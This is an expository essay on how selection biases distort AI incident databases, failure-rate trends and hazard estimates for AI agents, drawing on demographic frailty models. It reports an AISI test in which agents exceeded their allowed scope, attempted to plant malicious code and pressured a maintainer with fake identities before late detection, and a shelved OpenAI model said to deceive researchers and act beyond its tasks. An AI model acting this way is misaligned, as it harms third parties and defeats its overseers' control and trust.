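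Researchers who want to count incidents must undo some of this first. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID and AIM with a third public list, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). They treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. After screening and merging, 6,129 incidents up to September 2026 came from AIM, which had listed 9,218 that spring. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers credited incidents that AIM shared with the other two databases to those databases.

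### What researchers have found in the records

Several groups have used these databases to study which harms AI causes and who suffers them. Their counts include only incidents that passed the filters, and in some cases the filters could have produced the main result.

Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AIID. They accepted that news reports seldom contain enough technical detail to help engineers avoid a failure, so they studied how people and organisations responded. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged some reports as "responses", meaning official acknowledgements by the organisations that built or used the system. Of 163 reports with this tag, only five fitted the definition. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or company comments obtained by journalists.

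Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. They suggest that people demanded action because victims had nobody to hold to account.

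That may be right, but selection could produce the same pattern. Journalists may cover a car crash whether or not it causes an outcry, while an anonymous deepfake may make the news only if people protest. Suppose 100 crashes and 100 deepfakes happen, and 10 of each cause an outcry. Suppose also that the database records all the crashes and all 10 deepfakes that caused an outcry, but only 9 of the other 90 deepfakes. Then 10% of the recorded crashes and 53% of the recorded deepfakes (10 of 19) caused an outcry, although the true share is 10% for both. Comparing recorded cases does not avoid this problem, because the public response affects which cases are recorded.

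Li and colleagues studied incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC by hand. They left out AIM because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%), and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts, contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake nude image.

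An earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, which is plausible because deepfakes usually target someone other than the user. But the filters that affect which incidents get recorded would shift the result in the same direction. A fake video of a politician is meant to attract attention, while a user who gets a false medical answer from a chatbot may never learn that it was false.

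The recorded hallucinations fit this explanation. In all but one of the cases where they harmed civil liberties or other rights, someone had presented a model's false information in court. Judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to check what they read, so courts are among the places where people are most likely to discover a false statement.

The largest of these studies of harm, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coded 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what becomes public, since dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event to report.

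A small difference in how often the two harms are recorded could change their ranking in Jiao and colleagues' counts. The ratio of two harms in a database equals their true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities of being recorded. The counts include four times as many incidents of sexualisation as of compulsive use (316 / 79 = 4), so sexualisation is the more common harm only if it is less than four times as likely to be recorded. If it were ten times as likely, compulsive use would be 2.5 times as common. Jiao and colleagues do not make this calculation, and nobody knows the true ratio, but the invented filters above produced a gap of 240.

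The results also depend on how researchers classify incidents. In Jiao and colleagues' data, malicious use was the main failure in 228 incidents, or 17%, less than half the share in Li and colleagues' study. Jiao's team assigned each incident only one main failure, while Li's team counted every failure that contributed. Jiao's team also included AI that doesn't generate content, such as a weapons detector that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Two members of Jiao's team independently classified the same 150 incidents. Their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

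Agarwal and Nene note that AI incident databases contain many incidents from cars, social media and entertainment but few from critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity supply. In AIAAIC, 47% of the incidents were in the United States. A sector or country with few entries may have few failures, few AI systems or few English-speaking reporters, and we cannot tell which from the databases.

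### What companies report about themselves

Companies in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings provide a record independent of the news that can be used to check the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 9,001 incidents from the three databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

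In half of these incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system breaks down, makes an error or comes under attack, but for only 2% of social harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned of this type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk before or after the incident.

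The gap could have arisen because companies list some risks more often than others, regardless of what their own systems do. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. On average, 29% of social harms had an earlier disclosure in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data. The researchers conclude that companies disclose the harms that could cost them money. This fits the law, which exists to protect investors, though the researchers could not observe what any incident cost.

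The 67% is generous because a general warning counts as a match. For example, Tesla's earlier warning about accidents involving its driver-assistance features matched most of its later crashes. In their filings, the companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. A general warning shows that a company knew about a type of risk, but it doesn't record a specific failure.

All 1,901 incidents had already reached a public database, so the study can show which of them the filings omit, but not which incidents are missing from both records. The filings also don't cover most AI incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the regulator. OpenAI, which is not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

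### A failure that outsiders could not have explained

Some failures become public only because the organisation involved decides to publish them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had such a failure in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

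In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions the test did not allow against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

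The case barely passed several of the filters. The agents began acting outside the test's limits on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. The maintainer also detected the malicious code, but an outsider would have had little reason to attribute it to a government test. AISI could trace the code to its test because it had transcripts of every run.

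AISI then chose to publish its findings, and in October it followed with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Publishing such findings is part of AISI's job. A company that published the same result would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, so a lack of similar reports from other testers would be weak evidence that their tests went well. AISI does mention that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. AISI is also checking its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed, so even the organisation with the transcripts does not yet know how many such cases there were.

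### Misleading shares and averages

Readers often use incident records to judge which harms are becoming more important. Comparing each harm's share of the incidents can mislead them, because a share also depends on how many incidents involve other harms.

Suppose one harm occurs 10 times per million uses and all other harms together occur 30 times (these numbers are invented). If the database records every incident, the first harm accounts for 10 / 40 = 25% of them. Developers then fix many of the other problems, and the combined rate of the other harms falls to 15. The first harm's share rises to 10 / 25 = 40%, although its own rate has not changed and AI has become safer overall. Its share would rise even if its own rate fell to 8, provided the rate of the others fell to 10, since 8 / 18 = 44%.

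The same thing happens with causes of death. When fewer people die of infections, cancer causes a larger share of deaths even if nobody's risk of cancer has changed.

In an AI database the share also depends on the filters. If harm i occurs at rate rᵢ and has inclusion probability pᵢ, its share of the recorded incidents is

pᵢrᵢ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ).

Because only the products of p and r appear in this formula, halving the rate of the other harms has the same effect as halving their chance of inclusion. From the shares alone, we cannot tell whether a rise from 25% to 40% means that the other harms became rarer or that journalists lost interest in them.

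The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage. It describes some risks as gaining visibility relative to others, which is appropriately modest because a theme's growing share of coverage does not establish that the danger is growing.

Average severity can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that incidents have severities from 1 to 5, all equally common, so the true average is 3. A database that accepts only incidents of severity 2 or higher has an average of 3.5. If its editors raise the threshold to 4, the average rises to 4.5 and the number of entries halves, even though the failures themselves have not changed. Someone could conclude that AI failures had become rarer but more severe.

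This makes it hard to compare records with different thresholds. The AIID includes near harms, while some reporting laws cover only the most serious incidents, so average severity would be higher in the official records even if both drew on the same failures. Researchers' coding can raise the average further. When reports did not establish whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the worst outcome they could imagine.

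Most databases have no sharp threshold, but serious incidents are still more likely to make the news. Suppose that the inclusion probability is 0.1 for severity 1, 0.2 for severity 2, and so on up to 0.5 for severity 5. The average recorded severity is then

(1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 3.67.

The bias, which is the recorded average minus the true average, is about 0.67. In general, for severity or any other trait x,

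bias = Cov(x, p) / (average of p),

where Cov(x, p), the covariance, is the average of x × p minus the average of x times the average of p. It is positive if cases with a high x are more likely to be recorded, and zero if x makes no difference. In this example it is 1.1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.2, and dividing by the average inclusion probability of 0.3 gives 0.67.

This is the same kind of bias as the height gap between the children who died and those who lived, except that the chance of being recorded replaces the chance of dying. Again, more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the editors worked harder and doubled every inclusion probability, to between 0.2 for the mildest incidents and 1 for the worst. The covariance and the average would both double, so their ratio would not change. The database would have twice as many incidents, but their average severity would still be 3.67. To reduce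 the bias, the editors would have to raise the chance of inclusion by a larger proportion for mild incidents than for serious ones.

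## Why can a failure rate fall when no system has become safer?

Even a complete database of failures could mislead someone who followed a group of AI systems over time. Suppose a regulator knows when each of 1,000 deployments started and when it failed, and finds that the monthly failure rate has dropped by more than two thirds. The systems may have improved, but the rate would also drop if every system stayed exactly as likely to fail as on its first day, because the worst systems would fail early and the remaining ones would be safer on average.

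### Two groups whose risks never change

In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) worked through this effect in the simplest mixed population, one with only two kinds of member. Their article is about people, animals and machines. Extending it to AI deployments is an inference, and it applies only if a failure ends the deployment, for instance because the operator shuts the system down.

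In one of their examples, 80% of the members are fragile, with a hazard rate of 0.06, and 20% are robust, with a hazard rate of 0.01. If the members are deployments and time is measured in months, a fragile deployment has about a 6% chance of failing in any month and a robust one about a 1% chance, regardless of age.

A constant hazard rate μ removes the same proportion of the remaining units in every interval, so the share still running after t months is e^(−μt). The fragile share of the survivors is therefore

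π(t) = 0.8e^(−0.06t) / (0.8e^(−0.06t) + 0.2e^(−0.01t)).

An observer who cannot tell the two kinds apart sees only the combined rate. Each group contributes failures in proportion to how many of its members remain, so the combined rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by who has survived:

observed rate = π(t) × 0.06 + (1 − π(t)) × 0.01.

For 1,000 deployments, this gives the following figures.

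| Month | Fragile ones left | Robust ones left | Fragile share | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.050 |
| 25 | 179 | 156 | 53% | 0.037 |
| 50 | 40 | 121 | 25% | 0.022 |
| 75 | 9 | 94 | 9% | 0.014 |

The observed rate falls by 71% in 75 months, although no deployment has become safer. It keeps falling towards 0.01, the rate of the robust group.

When every unit's rate is constant, the observed rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the survivors, which is π(1 − π) × 0.05² here. The decline is therefore fastest when half of the survivors are fragile, around month 28. In *What Death Reveals about Life*, Wrigley-Field (2014) found the same pattern in models of human mortality, where selection works fastest when the frail and robust groups are about equal in size. A regulator could easily mistake the faster decline in the third year for the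 effect of a new safety rule.

Vaupel and Yashin give examples from outside demography. Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each person's risk may decline over time, or some may have reformed before their release while others never will. Machines often have a high failure rate when new, a low one in middle age and a higher one again as they wear out. The high rate at the start may come from a batch of "lemons", in which case no machine has improved with use.

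### When frailty varies continuously

Real deployments are unlikely to fall into just two groups, so demographers often let the frailty multiplier z take any positive value. A unit's hazard rate is still z times h₀(t), the rate for a unit of average frailty at launch. It is convenient to assume that z follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance v. Units differ more when v is larger and are all alike when v = 0.

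The calculation also uses the accumulated hazard H₀(t), the total of h₀ from launch to time t. If h₀ stays at 0.05 per month, H₀ reaches 1 after 20 months.

1. A unit with frailty z survives to time t with probability e^(−zH₀(t)), so frailer units disappear faster.
2. At launch, the number of units with frailty z is proportional to z^(1/v − 1) × e^(−z/v), which is the gamma distribution. Multiplying by the survival probability gives the number still running, which is proportional to z^(1/v − 1) × e^(−z(1/v + H₀(t))).
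3. This is another gamma distribution. The mean of such a distribution is 1/v divided by the number that multiplies z in the exponent. At launch that gives (1/v) / (1/v) = 1. Among the survivors it gives (1/v) / (1/v + H₀(t)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + vH₀(t)).
4. The observed rate is h₀(t) times the average frailty of the survivors:

observed rate = h₀(t) / (1 + vH₀(t)).

If h₀ stays at 0.05 and v = 1 (both invented values), the observed rate halves to 0.025 by month 20 and halves again by month 60. It keeps falling toward zero because a gamma distribution always includes some units with frailty close to zero.

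The observed rate can fall even while every unit deteriorates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that v = 1 and that the average unit's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.002 each month. Between months 32 and 60, that hazard rate rises from 0.064 to 0.12, but the observed rate falls from its peak of 0.032 to 0.026. A regulator would see an improvement over this period, although each unit's risk nearly doubled.

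Selection has little effect on the observed rate when few units have failed, unless the differences between units are enormous. The formula divides h₀ by 1 + vH₀(t), and H₀(t) is small when few units have failed. If H₀(t) is 0.02, which corresponds to about 2% of units failing, selection with v = 1 lowers the observed rate by only about 2%.

### Crossovers and early gains

Selection can make the worse of two groups look like the better one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of each supplier's deployments are robust and fail at a rate of 0.01 per month. The other half are fragile and fail at 0.03 for supplier A and 0.10 for supplier B. At launch the observed rates are 0.020 for A and 0.055 for B. The rates cross around month 27, and by month 50 A's is 0.015 and B's is 0.011.

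Supplier B now has a lower failure rate than A because nearly all of B's fragile deployments have failed, while many of A's are still running. The current rate is misleading because it leaves out the deployments that have already failed. Counting survivors from launch correctly ranks A ahead, since 415 of every 1,000 of its deployments have lasted 50 months, compared with 307 of B's.

Demographers have debated a crossover of this kind for decades. Wrigley-Field describes how Black people in the United States have higher death rates than white people for most of life, but lower recorded rates from around age 85. Selection could explain this, because fewer Black people survive to that age and those who do may be unusually hardy. Errors in recorded ages could also explain it.

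Vaupel and Yashin show that lower death rates among the young can raise the observed death rate among the old, because frail people who would have died in childhood now die at older ages. Medical care for the old then appears to be getting worse, even though nobody's risk in old age has increased.

Suppose that better testing halves both failure rates for the 1,000 deployments in the table above during the first 25 months and changes nothing afterwards. In month 50, 222 deployments are still running instead of 161, but 38% of them are fragile instead of 25%, so their observed failure rate is 0.029 instead of 0.022. A regulator who compared four-year-old systems from before and after the change would find that the better-tested ones fail 30% more often.

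Vaupel and Yashin add that reducing one cause of death can change the observed rate of another. A cure for cancer might raise the death rate from heart disease, even if the two diseases are independent in each individual, because the people it saves may be frailer than average.

### Trials whose effect seems to fade

Random assignment does not prevent these illusions. Suppose operators install a monitoring tool on a random half of a large set of deployments, with the same mix of 80% fragile and 20% robust as before. The tool permanently halves the failure rate of every deployment that has it. Researchers usually summarise such a trial with a hazard ratio, which is the hazard rate with the tool divided by the rate without it. The ratio is always 0.5 for each deployment, but the ratio observed between the two groups changes over time.

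| Month | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Observed hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 1.01 |

At month 75, 222 of every 1,000 deployments with the tool are still running, compared with 103 of every 1,000 without it. The tool has kept fragile deployments going, so they make up 38% of the survivors that have it and only 9% of those that don't. Because of this difference, the tool appears useless, and an operator might remove it to save money.

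Randomisation balances the two groups at the start, but *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that treatment and the other risk factors become linked among the survivors. Selection can also make a treatment seem to become more effective over time. Vaupel and Yashin show that this can happen when a treatment works for only some members of a population, because those members make up a growing share of the treated survivors.

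Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist, brought the problem to wide attention in *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* (2010). His example was a Women's Health Initiative trial that compared hormone therapy with a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year, about 0.70 after six years, and 1.24 overall. Hernán argued that the therapy could be harmful throughout, even though the ratios, taken literally, mean that it harmed women at first and protected them later. Susceptible women who took hormones would develop heart disease early, so the women left in the hormone group would be less susceptible than those left in the placebo group.

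The mechanism is real, but it probably explains little of what happened in this trial. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of the same size in which the true hazard ratio was always 1.81 and some women had an unmeasured trait that multiplied their risk by 25. Of 6,000 simulated trials, only one had an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none had a late ratio as low as 0.70. Late ratios that low were still extremely rare under other assumptions about the hidden trait.

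The gamma formula suggests why. Only 335 of about 16,600 women (2%) developed coronary heart disease during the trial, so selection had removed very few of the susceptible women. Abrahamowicz and colleagues suggest other explanations. Of the women assigned to hormones, 42% stopped taking them during the trial, which would weaken any effect. Among women who kept to their assigned treatment, the overall ratio was 1.50, still below 1.81, so the therapy's effect may really have changed over time. Chance could also have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for the late ratio was 0.42 to 1.14.

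In simulations, Abrahamowicz and colleagues found that even a tenfold difference in risk caused only modest bias when fewer than 15% of participants had the event. The monitoring tool is a much more extreme case, since 90% of the deployments without it had failed by month 75. Selection should therefore matter little for AI systems that seldom fail and stay in use, but it could matter a great deal if operators withdraw many systems.

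### Have the systems really improved?

AI systems do change after launch. A developer can patch a fault, an operator can learn which outputs to check, and users can learn what not to ask. Any of these would lower an individual deployment's hazard rate, and together they could produce the same falling curve without selection.

A system that has already lasted 75 months has a forecast chance of about 1.4% of failing in the next month, whether every system has improved or only the better ones are left. In the second case, that figure is an average across the systems that have lasted that long.

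The explanations do have different implications for new systems. If operators reduced the failure rate through experience, they could teach newcomers what they learned, and new deployments might start with a rate much lower than 0.050. If the decline came from selection, 80% of new deployments would still be fragile, and it would be more useful to identify those before launch. A buyer who chose a product because its five-year-old installations rarely fail could then find that a new one fails much more often.

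Researchers can also be too quick to assume selection. Wrigley-Field argues that neither crossovers nor death rates that level off in old age are clean evidence of hidden heterogeneity, though Vaupel and Yashin suggested that both could be clues to it. She found that most of the recent research on the Black-white crossover, once it had set aside errors in recorded ages, took selection for granted and did not consider that Black people's disadvantage might really diminish late in life. She argues that researchers should test this possibility, without claiming that it is true. Similarly, anyone who treats every fall in AI failure rates as a statistical artefact overlooks the possibility that some systems really have become safer.

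### One curve, many explanations

Wood and colleagues encountered this problem in the Oneota cemetery. They fitted a curve to the death rate at each age and showed that many different mixtures of frail and robust people would produce the same curve. Each mixture implies different risks for the people buried there, so no one could determine those individual risks from the curve, even with an unlimited number of skeletons from the same population.

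The gamma model shows how this happens. Let S(t) be the share of all deployments still running at time t. Averaging e^(−zH₀(t)) over the gamma distribution gives

S(t) = (1 + vH₀(t))^(−1/v).

It follows that 1 + vH₀(t) = S(t)^(−v). Substituting this into the formula for the observed rate gives

h₀(t) = observed rate × S(t)^(−v).

For any v the analyst chooses, this equation gives a path for the average unit's risk that reproduces the observed curve exactly. The next table shows these paths for the rates from Vaupel and Yashin's two groups, using three values of v.

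| Month | Observed rate | Average unit if v = 0 | Average unit if v = 0.5 | Average unit if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 25 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| 75 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.138 |

If all deployments are alike, each one becomes 71% less likely to fail. With v = 0.5, the average deployment's risk rises somewhat, then falls to slightly below its starting level. With v = 1, it almost triples. All three accounts fit the data perfectly, so no test of fit could distinguish them, but all three are wrong because the rates came from two groups whose risks never changed.

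To choose between explanations, an analyst needs another kind of information, such as patch dates or repeated observations of the same unit. Researchers can easily get repeated observations of an AI agent by giving it the same task more than once.

### Do AI agents become more reliable during a task?

The research organisation METR studied how AI agents' success depends on task length, measured by the time a human needs, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Tasks here correspond to deployments, human working time to months, and task difficulty to frailty.

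Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. This would happen if long tasks were chains of steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

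Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR reports that 80% horizons are generally a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict.

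In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his hypothesis was probably wrong. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

The constant s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

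The choice of curve matters most when work requires very high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take a human up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, that limit drops to about 3 seconds. Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, since other curves that fit the data about equally well give very different estimates.

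A falling hazard could mean that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes as they go. It could also mean that some tasks are harder than others per minute of human work, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If so, the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy, and the hazard averaged over all tasks will fall even if it is constant within each task.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that the success curve cannot distinguish these explanations. Under its frailty model, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 can come from tasks that each have k = 0.6 or any higher value, including 1 (a constant hazard) and 2 (a rising one), if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the estimate for real agents. The finding that changed Ord's mind is therefore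 compatible with his original hypothesis.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Attempting a task twice doubles the accumulated hazard but leaves the task's difficulty the same. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the accumulated hazard, so the chance of completing an hour-long task in both of two attempts should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task in one. In general, the equivalent single task is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k now describes the hazard within each task. With k = 2, the equivalent of two hour-long attempts would be a single task of about 85 minutes.

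Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the earlier release, including o3 and GPT-5. The later release gave less consistent results, and the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

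These estimates assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as an hour-long task on its own. Zhao tested a version of that assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using arithmetic chains whose first 24 steps were identical. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same difficulty with longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

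A long task can therefore be harder than a short one even over the steps they share. Success rates at the end of the task cannot distinguish this from a hazard that rises as the agent works. Zhao also checked the answers partway through each run, and found that in both models the hazard accumulated faster in the second half for at least some of the problems. Both models are well behind the best current agents, and arithmetic chains are much simpler than software projects. Still, METR's success curves do not establish that agents become more reliable during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to explain the apparent decline in hazard.

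## Which AI systems are no longer there to be counted?

Selection lowers a failure rate only if the systems that fail most also drop out of use. An AI system may drop out because its developer shelves it before release, an agency ends a pilot, an operator gives up on it after it fails, a court or regulator forbids it, or a new version replaces it. Some of these exits distort later statistics far more than others.

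### When an exit changes the average

Suppose that 30 of 100 deployments each fail ten times a year and the other 70 each fail once a year. That is 300 + 70 = 370 failures a year, an average of 3.7 per deployment. If operators then withdraw 15 of the 30 that fail more often, the remaining 85 deployments have 150 + 70 = 220 failures a year, an average of 2.6, although no system has improved.

Users are better off because they suffer 150 fewer failures a year. But if the operators fill the 15 empty places from the original mix, the new deployments will average 3.7 failures a year, not the 2.6 of the remaining deployments, and the overall average will rise to about 2.8.

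Suppose instead that a budget cut ends half of the deployments in each group. The remaining 50 have 150 + 35 = 185 failures a year, so the average is still 3.7. The number of incidents would halve, but the rate per deployment would be unbiased.

The earlier formula for database bias gives the same results, −1.1 in the first case and zero in the second, if each deployment's chance of staying in use replaces its chance of being recorded. An exit is informative if it is linked to the failure rate, whatever reason the operator gives.

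A government order can remove a system for reasons unrelated to its failures. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. The models returned on 1 July. Their absence could have biased an average failure rate if advanced models fail more or less often than simpler ones.

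### Systems that stop before launch

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

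OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra after finding deceptive behaviour, so the model is absent from deployment statistics. That is no flaw in a measure of how safe current systems are, because safety tests are meant to keep such models out of use. But an estimate of how often developers build models that deceive people would miss this one if it counted only released models. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI confirmed the decision, but a company that drops a model earlier may never mention it.

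Public records contain few exits of this kind. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC list for systems that organisations had stopped building or using. They found 91, of which 77 (85%) ended after deployment. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems, nine of which ended during planning, data collection or evaluation.

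The reasons differed too. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases, and a lack of money, staff or other resources to only four. Among the survey's 17 relevant cases, ethical concerns contributed to three and a lack of resources to nine. These 17 include five systems that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. The survey covered only 28 practitioners, recruited through professional networks, so it cannot establish how common each reason is. But the contrast is what one would expect if the public list depends on news coverage, since a project that runs out of money while collecting data has harmed nobody and gives journalists little to report.

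When an AI system is withdrawn because of cost, its exit can still be related to failure. Respondents usually gave several kinds of reason for one case, and an unreliable system may cost more because staff have to check its work. An analyst who treated every cost-related exit as unrelated to failure would then underestimate the bias.

Some systems are dropped after a pilot. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 cases in which public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned automated decision systems, mainly in North America and Europe. Eighteen were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43 cases, three ended during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after full use. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited an outside review while it was testing PRECOBS, a predictive policing system,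 and then decided not to adopt the system.

A pilot can be hard to distinguish from a deployment. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it, and two weeks later the state decided to stop using it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes this case in a study of campaigns against 40 algorithms.

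We can't tell from either study how often public bodies cancel AI systems. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching the media and official documents. Most of the governments they studied published no register of the systems in use.

### Systems that stop after a failure

Many of the exits in these studies were linked to failure. Doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions that Redden and colleagues examined. Among the 31 systems that ended after full use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

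The chance of withdrawal also depends on who can see the failures. Of the 40 algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had been abandoned by at least one operator. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used for judging people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to give up than algorithms that other procedures depended on. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, so their sample probably includes few systems that operators withdrew quietly.

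If operators mainly withdraw systems whose failures are visible, the record will improve faster than safety does. Suppose that, of the 30 fragile deployments in the example above, 15 fail in public and 15 fail unnoticed, and that the record includes half of the failures of the other 70 deployments. The record then contains 185 of the 370 failures a year, 150 from the fragile deployments and 35 from the others. If operators withdraw the 15 that fail in public, recorded failures fall by 81%, from 185 to 35, while actual failures fall by 41%, from 370 to 220.

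The organisations that built or used the abandoned algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study chose to stop most of them, and few explained why. Courts and regulators ended some of the others. A Dutch court stopped a system for detecting benefits fraud, and the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

Forced exits took much longer than voluntary ones, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts. A harmful system that stays in use during such a dispute remains in the population at risk, so selection works slowly. When an order removes the system, the average failure rate may drop suddenly, and an analyst who did not know about the order could mistake the drop for better engineering.

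### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The data on medical devices are better because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, so researchers know how many could have been recalled. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective trial on patients.

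Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls.

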